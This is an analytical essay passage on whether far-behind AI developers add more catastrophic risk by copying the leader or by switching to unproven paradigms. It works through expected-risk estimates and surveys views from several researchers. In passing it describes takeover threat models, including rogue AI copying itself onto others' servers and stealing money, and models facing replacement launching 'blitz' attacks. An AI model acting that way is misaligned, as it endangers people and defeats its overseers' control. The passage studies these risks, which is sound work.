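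Other dangers depend on who has the better system. An AI that breaks into computers does less damage if defenders have a stronger one that found the same weaknesses first. For this kind of threat, overtaking the leader makes a system much more dangerous, and one that only matches last year's frontier may not be very dangerous.

### Could the leader contain it?

A leader may be able to protect people from a dangerous system that someone else built. Pilz and colleagues suggest using the strongest models to fix security flaws before weaker models exploit them. Even when its models are no better, the leader can run more of them. But biology may favor attackers so heavily that a better model doesn't help much, because making a toxic agent can be easier than finding a cure.

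If a far-behind developer overtakes the leader, the former leader has only the second-best AI. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, is fairly optimistic about defense even then. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), he argues that if the strongest AI could turn forests and fields into factories and solar farms by 2030, the second strongest could fit buildings with sensors, lamps and filters by then.

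Defenses like these don't require the leader to foresee the new system, since an air filter works against a virus no matter who designed the virus. But somebody has to install them in advance. Governments may not pay to refit every building against a threat they don't expect, and a leader that has just discovered it is behind may have little time left to install anything.

Barten and Martin are more worried in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* (2025). They judge that attackers currently have a strong advantage in biology and a moderate one in computer security, though they call these assessments speculative. A defensive AI would have to obey the law, while a rogue one could steal money and copy itself onto other people's servers. Defenders would also have some advantages, including public trust and help from the authorities. But if winning in one area, such as biology, is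 enough to take over, strong defenses in other areas won't prevent a takeover.

Containment can change which method looks worse. Suppose the 10% and 60% in the first table don't account for anything the leader might do. If the leader could stop half of the copied systems, because it knows their weaknesses, but only a fifth of the unfamiliar ones, the risks would be 1% for copying and 0.96% for switching.

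### What failures and publications add

The inequality treats a failed attempt as harmless. Barten and Martin describe "blitz" attacks by AI systems that aren't capable enough to be confident of winning. They cite the philosopher Toby Ord, who points out that a model facing replacement within months might attack at the first opportunity, because waiting wouldn't improve its chances.

Suppose a failed attempt at an unproven paradigm does 1% as much harm as a catastrophe on average, while a failed attempt at copying does none. The expected harm of switching is then 2% × 60% + 98% × 1%, or about 2.2% of a catastrophe, slightly more than the 2% for copying. But an average of 1% is almost certainly too high, because most failures would be companies that ran out of money or search programs that produced nothing useful.

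A failed AI takeover attempt that did limited damage could even reduce total risk by warning other developers. Such a failure would be less likely if AI systems learned to judge their chances before they became capable of taking over, because they wouldn't attack until they expected to win.

Publication can spread the danger beyond the developer that made the discovery. Suppose a small developer has a 6% chance of finding a method that works and then a one-in-three chance of using it to build a dangerous system, which gives the original s of 2%. If it publishes the method instead, a leader with ten times the compute might have a 90% chance of building such a system, so the leader's s is 5.4%. Even if the leader's greater care halves q to 30%, its risk is 1.6%, more than the 1.2% from the small developer's own attempt.

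A far-behind developer could fail to overtake anyone and still indirectly cause a catastrophe by publishing a method that the leader then uses. The added risk is smaller if the leader would soon have found the method anyway. Publication also lets outside researchers look for problems.

### Why overtaking would probably be sudden

A far-behind developer that improves at the same rate as everyone else stays behind. So if a far-behind developer does overtake the leader, it probably made a sudden jump, even if such jumps are rare.

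This selection effect can be strong. As a hypothetical example, suppose 3% of far-behind developers find a large and sudden improvement, and half of those overtake the leader, while only one in 200 of the rest do. About three quarters of the developers that overtake the leader would then be ones that found such an improvement.

A jump would give other people little warning. Nobody would have spent years using weaker versions of the system and learning how they fail. Tools for studying a new architecture usually arrive months after it does, and the leading developer might not learn about the architecture until after losing its lead. Byrnes fears this situation most because he also expects the new system to be ruthless.

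Far-behind developers that overtake may also be more reckless than those that don't. Suppose half of far-behind developers skip safety tests, and skipping them doubles the chance of overtaking. Two thirds of those that overtake will then have skipped the tests. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager find that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely. Skipping tests would be more tempting in such races.

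It's less clear that developers far behind would do this, since the weakest laggards in *Safety Not Guaranteed* hold back. But a new paradigm could change their behavior by giving them a hope of winning that they didn't have before.

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that AI progress comes in jumps large enough to put one team far ahead. In *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness?* (2018), he points to research showing that most of the value of innovation comes from many small improvements. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who expects sudden jumps, had cited AlphaGo Zero, which discarded human knowledge of Go and played better without it. Hanson replied that one large advance shouldn't change anyone's estimate much, just as one large earthquake is little evidence of how often they happen, though two in a row would be stronger evidence.

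As a test, Hanson proposed that if machine learning depended on a few huge advances more than other fields do, its citations should be concentrated on fewer papers. In most fields, the spread of citations is similar after adjusting for each field's average. But he was predicting what the machine learning data would show, and he conceded that citations might reflect a paper's rank within its field rather than the size of its contribution.

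Many small innovations can also produce one big jump in results. A commenter on Hanson's post gives the first nuclear bomb as an example. The improvements that led to it had no effect on the size of the largest nuclear explosion until together they raised it from nothing to 22 kilotons. AI Impacts makes a related distinction in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*. Jumps in an existing trend seem to be rare, but anything that starts at zero has to rise above zero at some point.

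A jump smaller than the historic ones might also be enough in a field that moves as fast as AI. Besides the ten largest jumps, AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* found 53 that were smaller or less certain.

If Hanson is right, jumps are less likely and s(new) is lower, which also weakens the selection argument. If jumps were ten times rarer than in the example, they would account for only about a quarter of the cases in which a developer overtakes. The argument therefore depends on gradual overtaking being almost impossible. That assumption seems reasonable while the leader keeps investing, but a ban or a major accident could stop the leader and let a slower rival pass it.

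A system may also improve suddenly and still be fairly familiar. If a developer made its training data ten times as useful, it would jump ahead with an ordinary transformer, and existing safety tests would probably still work on that model.

### Will everyone copy the first success?

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, expects advanced AI systems to be much more alike. In *Homogeneity vs. heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios* (2020), he predicts that they will all be aligned with people's goals to about the same degree. He gives these reasons:

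- Training the first advanced system will cost far more than running it, so its owner will run many copies rather than train a new system for each job.
- Most other organizations will find it cheaper to buy or license that system than to train a competitor.
- Rivals that insist on their own system, such as governments worried about national security, will copy the method that worked because a failed training run is so expensive.
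- Developers will use the first system to help build later ones, which will tend to have similar alignment.
- More reckless developers will eventually be able to build something equivalent, but by then the frontier will have moved far ahead of them.

The record of Moonshot and Z.ai supports the prediction that rivals will copy what works. But they and many other companies have trained their own models instead of licensing the leader's, so there is more variety than Hubinger expected. A commenter on the essay also argued that systems built with the same algorithms could differ in alignment because developers fine-tune them on different data. Hubinger replied that once a system is general enough, fine-tuning mostly sets its task and doesn't change whether it is really trying to do that task.

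Most of his reasons assume that training is expensive. If a new paradigm made it cheap, small developers could afford to try many versions, and the systems they built might differ a lot.

If Hubinger is right, one more copy of the leader's system adds little risk of an accident. A copy of a well-aligned system is probably well aligned too. If the leader's system is badly misaligned, it may cause a catastrophe whether or not anyone copies it. So the q for copying should include only the catastrophes that wouldn't have happened otherwise, and it could be much lower than 10%. If q is 1%, the risk from copying would be 0.2%, a sixth of the 1.2% for switching.

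This reasoning doesn't apply as well to misuse. If the leader's system refused to help a criminal, a copy with weak safeguards might still do so. Every developer that can build a dangerous system also makes it harder for governments to keep such systems away from malicious users.

Copying could also spread the faults of an unproven paradigm. If a far-behind developer succeeded with a new method, the leader would probably adopt it. Hubinger thinks many organizations would copy a design even after it had shown safety problems. Other developers might then model their systems on the far-behind developer's, and its q would understate the total danger.

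### Which estimates decide it

The case that unproven paradigms are more dangerous starts with how little risk another copy of the leader's system adds. The leader has usually had a similar system for months, and its tests and defenses will partly work on a copy. A developer that succeeds with something new gets none of this help, and its system may have no visible reasoning to monitor. Several such developers, each with even a small chance of success, could together pose more risk than another copier.

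People who think unproven paradigms are only less likely to succeed, not more dangerous, can point out that developers with little compute have rarely reached the frontier by a different route. Copying the leader is a far more reliable way to reach dangerous capabilities, and it spreads them to more people. If the leader's systems are becoming harder to monitor, copying them will also become more dangerous, which narrows the difference between q(copy) and q(new).

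The next table gives the chance of success above which an unproven paradigm is worse than copying, assuming that copying has a 20% chance of reaching a dangerous capability.

| q for copying | Threshold if q for the new paradigm is 60% | Threshold if it is 100% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 3.3% | 2% |
| 50% | 17% | 10% |

Someone who thinks a copy of today's AI would be nearly harmless should worry about a far-behind developer switching to a new paradigm, even if the paradigm has less than a 1% chance of working. They would have much less reason to think switching is worse than copying if they thought the copy had an even chance of causing a catastrophe. So the people most pessimistic about today's AI should often be the least worried about the switch, unless they think the new paradigm is likely to work.

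Of the two disputed estimates, the one for a copy's added risk is probably easier to improve, because many copies already exist and researchers can compare their behavior and misuse with those of the originals. The chance that an unproven paradigm will work is harder to estimate, and making the paradigm less dangerous could change that chance. *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that making a risky technology safer can encourage states to deploy it when they would otherwise have waited. Developers might likewise invest more in a safer paradigm.

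The comparison depends less on how dangerous a successful system would be, q(new), than on how likely the new method is to succeed, s(new). Raising q(new) from 60% to 100% increases the risk by only two thirds, while s(new) could plausibly be anything from nearly zero to several percent. Evidence that a new method kept a tenfold saving in a large training run would therefore change the answer more than another demonstration of how it might go wrong.
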